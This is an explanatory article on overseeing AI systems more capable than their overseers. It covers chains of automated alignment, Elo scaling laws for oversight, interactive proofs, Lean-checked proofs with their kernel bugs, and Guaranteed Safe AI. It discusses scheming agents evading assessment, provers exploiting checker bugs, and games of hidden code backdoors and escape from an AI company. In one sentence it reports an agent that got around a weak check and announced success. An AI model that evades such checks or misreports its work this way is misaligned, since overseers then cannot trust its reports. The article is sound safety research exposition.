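# Oversight protocols for AI systems far more capable than their overseers

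## What it means to oversee a far more capable system

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people, or AI systems they trust, can check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. The overseer does the checking and can be a person, a team, a smaller AI model or an ordinary computer program. The overseen system is the AI whose answers, plans or code need checking. The capability gap is how much better the overseen system is than its overseer at the task under review. The gap can be wide for one task and absent for another. For example, a pocket calculator can catch multiplication errors made by a system that is far better at the rest of mathematics.

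This is a practical problem because developers train AI models partly on human judgement. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. A person who had to rate one of its moves would have little basis for judging it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives an example where the difficulty is length. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions, so a model that drafts such documents needs feedback on every passage, but no developer can afford to have experts read an entire contract closely for each training example.

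The DeepMind plan aims for a verdict as good as a human overseer could give after understanding all of the system's reasons and reflecting on them without limit. Proposals differ in how they try to approach that standard, and above all in whether they need the capability gap between overseer and system to stay small.

### Keeping the gap small

A leading plan uses each generation of AI to help establish that the next can be trusted. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes how it would work. Human researchers and many copies of Agent N study how to align Agent N+1, that is, how to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. They then estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a goal of its own. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the work on Agent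 N+2. The first agent, Agent 0, must be trustworthy from the start. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the current agent will be able to do the research needed to align the next.

Part of this already works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 took over the later training of an unfinished version of another model, Claude Opus 4.8. On Petri, an automated alignment audit, the resulting model came close to the 72% scored by the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The paper's methods train for about half an hour on one graphics chip against fixed benchmarks, so an automated researcher can try hundreds of ideas. But feedback on capability is easier to get than feedback on alignment, so over many generations alignment may improve more slowly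 than capability.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on such chains. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to get past it, and they rate the players on the Elo scale from chess. A guard with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so a guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. In a chain of generations every guard has to win, and the chances multiply.

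Suppose a guard has an advantage in the game worth 400 points against an opponent of equal general ability, and the system to be overseen is 1,200 points above the first guard. A point of general ability is worth a point of skill at the game on both sides. If the first guard oversees the system directly, it is effectively 800 points behind and succeeds about 1% of the time. If the gap is divided into six steps of 200 points, each guard is effectively 200 points ahead and has a 76% chance of winning, so the chance of winning all six games is about 19%. Using seven steps would improve the odds in each game but slightly reduce the chance of winning them all, because there is one more game to win. Without the guard's 400-point advantage, extra steps do not help at all.

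Small steps are necessary here but not enough. When Engels and colleagues fitted their model to games between real language models, the chance of getting safely across a 400-point gap in general ability was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% when the overseer had to spot a hidden backdoor in computer code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. These are simplified games between older models, and the exact percentages probably matter less than the fact that the chances of success at each step multiply.

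Bowkis and colleagues describe a failure that nobody would notice at the time. The estimate for Agent N+1 rests on tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement errs systematically, such as deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about behaviour in deployment, or whether fifty experiments by copies of one model count as fifty separate pieces of evidence. Even if no agent is scheming at the outset, an overconfident estimate can put a misaligned agent on the team that assesses its successor. The DeepMind plan also relies on gradual progress. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI capabilities do not usually jump by large amounts, and so concentrates on risks that current or near-future methods can address.

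Another way to keep the capability gap small is to agree on a limit to it. On 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI applies this reasoning even to perfectly aligned AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The proposal does not specify where the first limit should lie or who would enforce it.

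Its measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that this kind of measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The units also differ between companies. Models predict text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. That lowers their perplexity per token, so they would look closer to any fixed limit, as Davidmanheim (2026) observed in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Even a perfect version of the score would describe only the model, but the capability gap also depends on the overseer and the task.

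### Finding and checking

A different kind of guarantee would make it unnecessary to measure or limit the capability gap. It would ensure that any system, however capable, has at most a small probability of getting a false claim past the overseer. An ordinary logic puzzle provides this kind of guarantee.

A puzzle might have 100 yes-or-no variables and 400 clues. Each clue names three variables and offers three ways to satisfy it, for example "variable 7 is yes, or variable 31 is no, or variable 88 is yes". There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to fill in the variables, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Better search methods are far faster on many puzzles of this kind, but nobody knows one that is fast on all of them.

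To check a proposed solution, the checker goes through the clues one at a time, looks up three values for each, and stops if a clue fails. Checking all 400 clues takes perhaps an hour with a pencil. A wrong solution breaks at least one clue, so this procedure always catches it, whether the proposal came from a child, a supercomputer or a system trying to deceive the checker. Doubling the puzzle to 200 variables and 800 clues squares the number of candidates but only doubles the work of checking.

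Go has the same feature. No human player could have told AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, which move to make next, yet it reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute this to how easily a computer can work out who has won a finished game. The final position is much easier to judge than a single move, so a great deal depends on what the overseer chooses to check.

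Computer scientists typically treat a procedure as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Checking a proposed solution to the puzzle takes polynomial time, but trying all 2ⁿ candidates does not, because each additional variable doubles the work.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time procedure can check. For example, "Does this puzzle have a solution?" belongs to NP, and the proof is the solution. In symbols, the answer to a question x is yes exactly when the checking procedure M gives M(x, w) = 1 for some string w whose length is at most polynomial in the length of x.

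A system that claims the puzzle has no solution cannot prove it by showing one set of values, and nobody knows a form of proof for such claims that is always short. The puzzle can also be turned into a game in which two players take turns fixing the variables, and the first player wins if every clue holds at the end. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is a harder problem. A computer can do it by following one line of play at a time and keeping notes only on that line, which takes little memory, but it may have to go through 2¹⁰⁰ lines. Problems of this sort belong to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time.

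A weak checker can still verify some answers from a far more powerful system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build on research into interactive proofs (IP). Adi Shamir published the field's best-known theorem, IP = PSPACE, in 1992. It means that a polynomial-time checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE by asking a series of partly random questions of a single untrusted party with unlimited computing power.

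### Provers, verifiers and oracles

The prover is the strong, untrusted party that argues for an answer, and the verifier is the weak, trusted party that accepts or rejects it. A protocol specifies which messages they exchange and how the verifier decides.

A protocol has completeness if the verifier accepts a correct claim that a prover honestly defends. It has soundness if the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the dishonest prover does. Neither property is useful without the other, since a verifier that rejects every claim is perfectly sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify the two properties by requiring the verifier to accept a correct claim with probability at least c and a false one with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. The puzzle check has c = 1 and s = 0. Repetition can make a protocol with c = 2/3 and s = 1/3 much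 more reliable. If the parties run it 101 times with fresh randomness and the verifier goes by the majority, a false claim succeeds at most about three times in 10,000.

How well soundness protects an overseer against a very capable system depends on which provers it covers. Statistical soundness holds against provers with unlimited computing power, so an overseer can rely on it without estimating how much stronger the system is. Computational soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, and it usually rests on an assumption that some problem is too hard for them, such as finding two documents with the same cryptographic fingerprint. A system that could solve the problem might be able to get a false claim accepted, so an overseer who relies on computational soundness has to believe that the system is within the assumed limits.

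The verifier in the puzzle applies written rules, but no such rules exist for much of what people want from AI. A lawyer can say whether a contract clause is ambiguous, but nobody can write that judgement down as an exact program. Theorists represent it with an oracle, a source of answers that the parties can query but not inspect. Formally, an oracle is a function that takes a string of fixed length and returns 0 or 1, and each query counts as a single step. In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the oracle stands for human judgement and other outside information, such as search results or camera readings. During training, the verifier's queries are questions to human raters, so a useful protocol must need few of them. The provers must predict the answers from what they have learned about people.

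IP = PSPACE holds for problems with exact definitions but fails once the computation can consult an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restore efficient checking by having two provers compete before the verifier, which is the idea behind debate.

A guarantee can thus be mathematically correct and still not cover the case an overseer faces. Whether it does depends on what the verifier checks, who must be honest or capable for the guarantee to hold, and which gap between overseer and system the protocol bridges. In the puzzle, the verifier checks the solution against the 400 clues, so if whoever wrote them down forgot one, a flawless check can approve a wrong solution. That check requires honesty only from the checker, whereas soundness in a debate depends on a capable opponent who challenges the false claim. The theorems let a slow verifier check a fast prover, but an overseer may instead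 lack a fact that the system has learned, or an intuition that the system cannot put into words, and a faster computer would supply neither.

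## Machine-checked proofs in mathematics

A mathematical proof can do the same job as the list of values in the logic puzzle. If the prover writes it out in enough detail, a simple program can check every step, however hard the proof was to find. Proof assistants are software for writing and checking such proofs. Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Lean users share Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on.

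### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement and its proof are separate pieces of code. The proof is a term, an expression that combines definitions, rules of logic and earlier theorems. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, works out what the term proves and compares the result with the statement. This line, for example, states and proves that 7 is odd:

```
theorem seven_is_odd : ∃ k : Nat, 7 = 2 * k + 1 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
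```

The part before `:=` is the statement that 7 = 2k + 1 for some natural number k. The term after it consists of the number 3 and `rfl`, the rule that anything equals itself. The kernel substitutes 3 for k, calculates 2 × 3 + 1, finds 7 on both sides and accepts the proof. If the term contained 4 instead of 3, the two sides would be 7 and 9, and the kernel would reject the proof.

Arithmetic alone cannot prove a claim about infinitely many numbers, such as "if n is odd, then n + 2 is odd", so the proof term is a function. Given any n and a k with n = 2k + 1, it returns k + 1 and a proof that n + 2 = 2(k + 1) + 1. The kernel checks this function once, with n and k left as symbols, which proves the claim for every odd number. Long proofs consist of many such steps.

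The kernel is the verifier here, and the person or AI who writes the term is the prover. The check doesn't depend on how the prover arrived at the number 3. If Lean's rules are consistent and the kernel follows them, no prover, however powerful, can write a term that proves a false statement, so the check has statistical soundness with no chance of error. Completeness is more limited, because the prover has to write out the whole proof, and some true statements can't be proved from Lean's rules.

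### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. It came as 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, with no accompanying paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading 250,000 pages at a page a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 17 months.

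The statement, on the other hand, fits on a line or two. It concerns the zeta function ζ, which takes a complex number s and returns another. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition s ≠ 1 is there because ζ has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described the formal definition of ζ and statement of the hypothesis, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to choose the wording.

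On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the blog Xena. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem matched a separate file containing only the statement. Several proof-checking kernels, written by different programmers in different languages, had accepted the proof. The kernels checked a plain data file exported from the project, because compiling a Lean project can run commands on the computer, and nobody had read the 17 million lines to see whether any were malicious.

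The timings show how much easier it is to check a proof than to find one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, checked a 61.6-gigabyte exported proof. The checker nanoda took just under 28 minutes. Another checker, con-leche, accepted almost 1.5 million declarations (definitions and theorems) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads. An older release of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one construction in the proof. This failure of completeness posed no danger, and the newer release accepted the same file.

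Volunteers tried to shrink the proof by deleting code that the final theorems did not use, but they could remove only about 8%, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines. An ordinary computer with 24 gigabytes of memory can build it in one to two hours, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked both versions. All six kernels used to test the rewrite accepted it, and its theorems were identical to those of the original. Because the kernels check each proof from scratch, nobody had to compare the 76,000 lines with the original 17 million to be sure that the rewrite had kept the argument intact.

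### Errors in a proof that people had accepted

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and a twentieth-century theorem lists them all. Its proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the proof in Lean that is 43.1 million lines long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days.

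Axiom reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that most of the problems the formalization exposed in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses. But 34 were noteworthy, and the most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found an issue in a published argument for the theorem and proved it by another route. As Cook (2026) puts it in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, the theorem was true although its proof was wrong. A human reader can pass over a gap that looks easy to fill, but in Lean a gap leaves the term incomplete until somebody fills it or finds a way round it.

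### What people still have to trust

A prover who may add assumptions can prove anything. Lean lets a user declare any statement an axiom, and the keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so a checker also has to list the axioms on which a theorem depends. Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard axioms in the Riemann proof. Roughly, they make equivalent statements equal, make objects equal when a definition groups them as equivalent, and allow choosing an element from any nonempty collection. Mathematicians use all three routinely.

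The kernel is a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that anyone who starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it when it is even, or triples it and adds one when it is odd, will eventually reach 1. The official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check certain arguments in one kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Nanoda did check those arguments but accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. The developers had a fix for the kernel bug an hour after it was reported to them.

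Responding to the episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel, and that other proof assistants had had such bugs too. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with one of OpenAI's cybersecurity models had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one. This is decent evidence for running several checkers, but weaker evidence that they would stop a prover that deliberately looks for bugs in two checkers that the same false proof could exploit.

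Greater ability cannot help a prover get around the kernel's rules, but it can help it find places where the software departs from them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. He attributes the 2026 spike in discovered bugs to AI models having become very good at finding them.

Breitner's con-leche is a checker with its own proof of correctness. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts is consistent, provided that set theory is. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler or the other software that runs it. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, Rust. Some circularity remains because Lean's official kernel checked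 the correctness proof. Claude also wrote con-leche and its proof, under Breitner's close supervision, and then helped to find the Riemann proof that con-leche checked. An overseer who worries about one model building both the proof and its checker can use nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey developed separately.

Errors can also occur in the software and hardware beneath the kernel. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, showed that a bug in Lean's handling of text strings made a nonsensical proof appear to have been checked. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, so a checker that does not run on Lean's own software was worth having. Faulty memory or a faulty processor could in principle also produce a wrong verdict. Repeating the check on different machines makes that very unlikely, and dozens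 of people obtained the same exported file.

### When the statement is wrong

None of these safeguards helps if the statement does not mean what people think. Buzzard's Xena post gives a short example:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

A Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in the natural numbers for n > 2 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement compiles without an error, although no proof of it could. The opposite mistake, assuming a condition that nothing can satisfy, is more dangerous because it makes a statement trivially true, and every kernel will accept a correct proof of it.

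Sometimes the Lean code proves a real theorem but a smaller one than readers might assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard's post examines the 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

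Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found a different mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. The Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also show that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. These findings are a good reason not to treat a checked translation as a check of the original text. But if people have read and approved a theorem's formal statement, the Lean proof establishes that statement even if the written argument is wrong.

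But reading the statement can take a lot of work. In November, a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For the finite simple groups, the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no infinite family. He considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof would have been impossible if a definition had left a group off the list, because the theorem would have been false. But a definition that was too loose and let in extra groups would only have made the theorem easier to prove.

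The usual remedy is to put the statement in a short, separate file. *The Herzog–Schönheim Conjecture for Solvable Groups* (2026) does this for a result about dividing a group into parts. The file uses only Mathlib and one definition copied from a public collection of formal conjectures, so a reader can check the statement without reading the proof. Mathematicians can compare such a file with shared definitions, which people who write specifications for AI behaviour mostly lack.

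### Knowing and understanding

The checks settled whether the Riemann hypothesis is true but did not show why. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes predicted on the day of the release that, if the code held up, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

The second version of Rubinstein's guide to the proof, from 22 November, has 265 pages, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. A number theorist can follow the outline but has to rely on the Lean code for the hardest parts. With the classification of the finite simple groups, by contrast, specialists could explain the strategy while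 a published argument for one of the key theorems was wrong.

Knowing that a theorem is true is enough to use it safely in another proof. Someone who also understands it may see which other problems the method could solve, or notice that a definition fails to capture the intended idea. Lean cannot judge whether a definition does this, so the certification of the Riemann proof depended on number theorists as well as on kernels.

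## Formal guarantees about AI systems and the physical world

A computer program is a mathematical object, so a proof assistant can check claims about programs as well as numbers. Some researchers want to use such checks to control powerful AI. The AI could propose any program or plan, but people would run or carry it out only if it came with a proof that the result meets a specification, a formal statement of what a proof or program has to establish. This already works for some software but is much harder for actions in the physical world.

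### A program that carries its proof

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, give a small example from banking software. One specification for the function that opens an account is:

for every account number a and every ledger L, if a is not in L, then balance(a, create(a, L)) = 0.

Suppose the ledger is a list of pairs, each with an account number and a balance. The function *create* puts the pair (a, 0) at the front. The function *balance* reads the list from the front and returns the first balance it finds next to a. After *create* runs, *balance* must return 0 because the first pair it reads is (a, 0). This one-step proof covers ledgers of any length, whereas a test covers only the ledgers it is run on.

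A terrible program could meet the same specification. If *create* discarded the old ledger and returned a new one containing only (a, 0), the theorem would still hold, but every other customer would lose their account. To rule this out, someone has to think of adding a second specification: for every other account b, balance(b, create(a, L)) = balance(b, L).

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose running all powerful AI on this principle. They divide the work into discovering the knowledge a task needs, writing the specification, writing the program and proving that it meets the specification. AI would do most of this, but people would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them notice omissions. AI would not be allowed to write the proof checker, which would rule out con-leche, the checker written by Claude. Chips would run only programs that had a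 valid proof, and drones and DNA synthesisers would also need one to operate.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that highly capable AI can be controlled only if its safety is mathematically proven. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events violates it, and a capable enough adversary may find that sequence. This is a good argument about a completely described computer. It is weaker for a laboratory or a city, where a proof might cover every event in the description but miss a harmful one that the description leaves out.

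### World model, specification and verifier

The bank specification relates a program's inputs to its outputs. Most safety claims are about consequences, so checking them also requires a description of how the world responds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) therefore combines a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces the guarantee. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

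In the formal version, a policy π gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because some uncertainty has no known probabilities. For example, nobody can say how likely a visitor is to step in front of a robot, so the model can include every possibility. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the policy and model together, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). For a delivery robot, ψ could be the highest probability, over everything m allows, of hitting a person within an hour. The robot would pass if that number were below, say, one in a million.

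Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. For the world model, level 0 means there is none, and assumptions about the world are left implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against human-made models. Level 3 is a causal model that experts have fully audited, and level 4 adds a proof that the model is a faithful simplification of physics. At level 5, no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. The bank theorem comes close to level 5 because it assumes only that the computer runs the program correctly.

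Specifications range from none at all (level 0) to one that would encode everything people might want in every context (level 7). Level 1 relies on human judges' intuitions, level 2 on plain-language rules that an AI interprets, and level 3 on hand-written formal rules for limited properties. Level 4 uses formal rules, with neural networks representing human concepts. At level 5, AI writes the parts of the specification and people audit them. Level 6 consists of hand-written rules for broad properties.

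Level 0 verifiers give no guarantee, and level 1 verifiers rely on ad hoc tests. The next levels use standardised tests and automated searches for failures, and levels 6 and 7 use methods that would cover every case if they ran for ever. At level 8, a search that stops early still gives a measure of how much it has left uncovered. Level 9 gives a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 gives a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8. They consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the proof checker.

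A high grade for one part does not make up for a low grade for another. For example, a perfect proof about a simulator that nobody understands guarantees only how the simulator behaves, which may differ from how the physical world behaves.

### Where a claim about harm stalls

One of the framework's examples is a household robot that fetches things and must not harm anyone. Suppose a resident with a headache asks it for two paracetamol tablets. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues define an action as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one.

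To apply it, somebody has to assign numbers to the outcomes. Suppose a cured headache is worth 0.9, a lasting headache 0.7 and liver damage 0.1, with the default at 0.8. If the resident has already taken the maximum dose today, bringing the tablets is harmful because it leads to liver damage, whereas refusing would have led to a lasting headache. If the resident has taken none, refusing is harmful because the headache lasts, whereas bringing the tablets would have cured it. Without information about which case holds, the robot has no provably harmless option. If the default is 0.6 instead, refusing is harmless in both cases.

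The verifier only has to make a few comparisons, which it can do easily. The difficulty comes earlier, in building the world model and writing the specification. The world model has to cover what the resident swallowed this morning and how their liver will respond, and the specification needs a default that cannot be determined by measurement. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that putting their definition into a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

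### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson argues against such guarantees in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. His main objection is that the proofs would hold only for simplified and uncertain models of the world. Engineers formally verified the onboard software of the Mars lander Perseverance, for instance, but this did not guarantee that it would land, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor failed. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replies to Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

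Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 20 or 49, and that prediction may be enough for the proof. The model can likewise allow for a person doing any of a thousand things, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. But a model loose enough to be certainly right may rule out every useful action, as happened to the robot with the tablets.

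Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Ammann therefore suggests proving only that a simple, trusted backup controller could still take over safely during the next few steps, and switching to it before it can no longer do so. This seems sound for a machine with a safe state to return to, but somebody must still estimate ε, which the proof cannot supply.

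Formal guarantees are harder to obtain in biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proving DNA sequences harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann thinks a cruder check would be enough for viruses. It would compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair could let the virus in. This would also ban some useful gene therapies, and Ammann acknowledges that the wider defence system built on it is beyond current capabilities. The framework's own example of DNA screening also covers toxic chemicals, which a test for viral entry would not catch.

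Critics also doubt that anyone can define harm formally. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. Ammann's answer is to specify safety separately for each use, by listing the states a system must not enter. For example, a proof could show that the robot will never bring more than eight tablets in 24 hours. That rule is precise and useful, but it does not cover other tablets the resident may have, such as in a handbag. Ammann does not propose the approach for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain.

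Ammann intends Guaranteed Safe AI for systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a cautious but correct model of human psychology. One partial answer in the post is to require a proof that the AI's solution is the only one possible. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, so it has at most one bit to influence anyone with. The commenter also asked how much economically valuable work has only one possible solution. Probably not much does, since most plans and programs have many acceptable versions.

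Dickson also thought proponents were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe objected that the framework proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues allows specifications that include probabilities of harm. That is a fair defence of their proposal, but Tegmark and Omohundro do write about AI that provably never lies or escapes.

Tegmark and Omohundro agree that the inner workings of large language models look too messy for formal verification, and propose using AI to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described doing this with a network that had learned to add, which he called a toy example. An automated tool wrote Python code for the network's algorithm, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the code adds any numbers correctly.

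Another option is to leave the network as it is and have AI find a certificate for its behaviour. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) gives the example of a Lyapunov function, which assigns a kind of energy to each state of a system. If the energy is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else and at least 10% lower after every step, the system must settle towards the desired state. Finding such a function for a network that controls a power grid may be very hard, but checking one takes far less work. The result again depends on the model of the grid.

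### AI-written verified code in 2025 and 2026

The old obstacle to verifying software was that people had to write the proofs by hand. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean. On an older test that asked only for Dafny verification, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. By July 2026, general coding agents were outperforming specialised proof systems, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026).

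Whole projects are harder than single functions, because a change in one file can break proofs in another. Vero has 43 projects with 2,705 specifications in total, and the best agent that Ye and colleagues tested in 2026 wrote and proved everything in 27 of the projects. Ten were too hard for any of the agents. After the formalisation of the finite simple groups, it would be surprising if agents kept failing at proofs of this size for long.

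Writing the specification may be the more lasting problem. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications for 500 real software issues. In one, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the box around the plot to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one. Without the second condition, a program could pass by drawing an enormous box.

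Ma and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of its fixes that passed all the ordinary tests were still wrong for some input. When the model received a correct formal specification, the share of issues it resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other AI models. Most of the specifications that failed covered only part of the required behaviour, like the bank specification that allowed the other accounts to disappear.

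*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes similar errors in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One encoder was correct for only one set of parameters, and a key derivation with a transposition error passed every proof. The paper also reports that an agent got around a weak check and announced success.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these guarantees since mid-2024. Dalrymple, the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme, wanted to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI because general models were likely to gain most of the necessary skills anyway, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and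 a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

Ammann, the current director, published a new plan in May 2026. It moves £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools for modelling and proof, and starts with cybersecurity. Ammann now thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, so the programme focuses on making society more resilient. The programme ends in late 2027. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites proposals for applications and expects to fund a small number of them.

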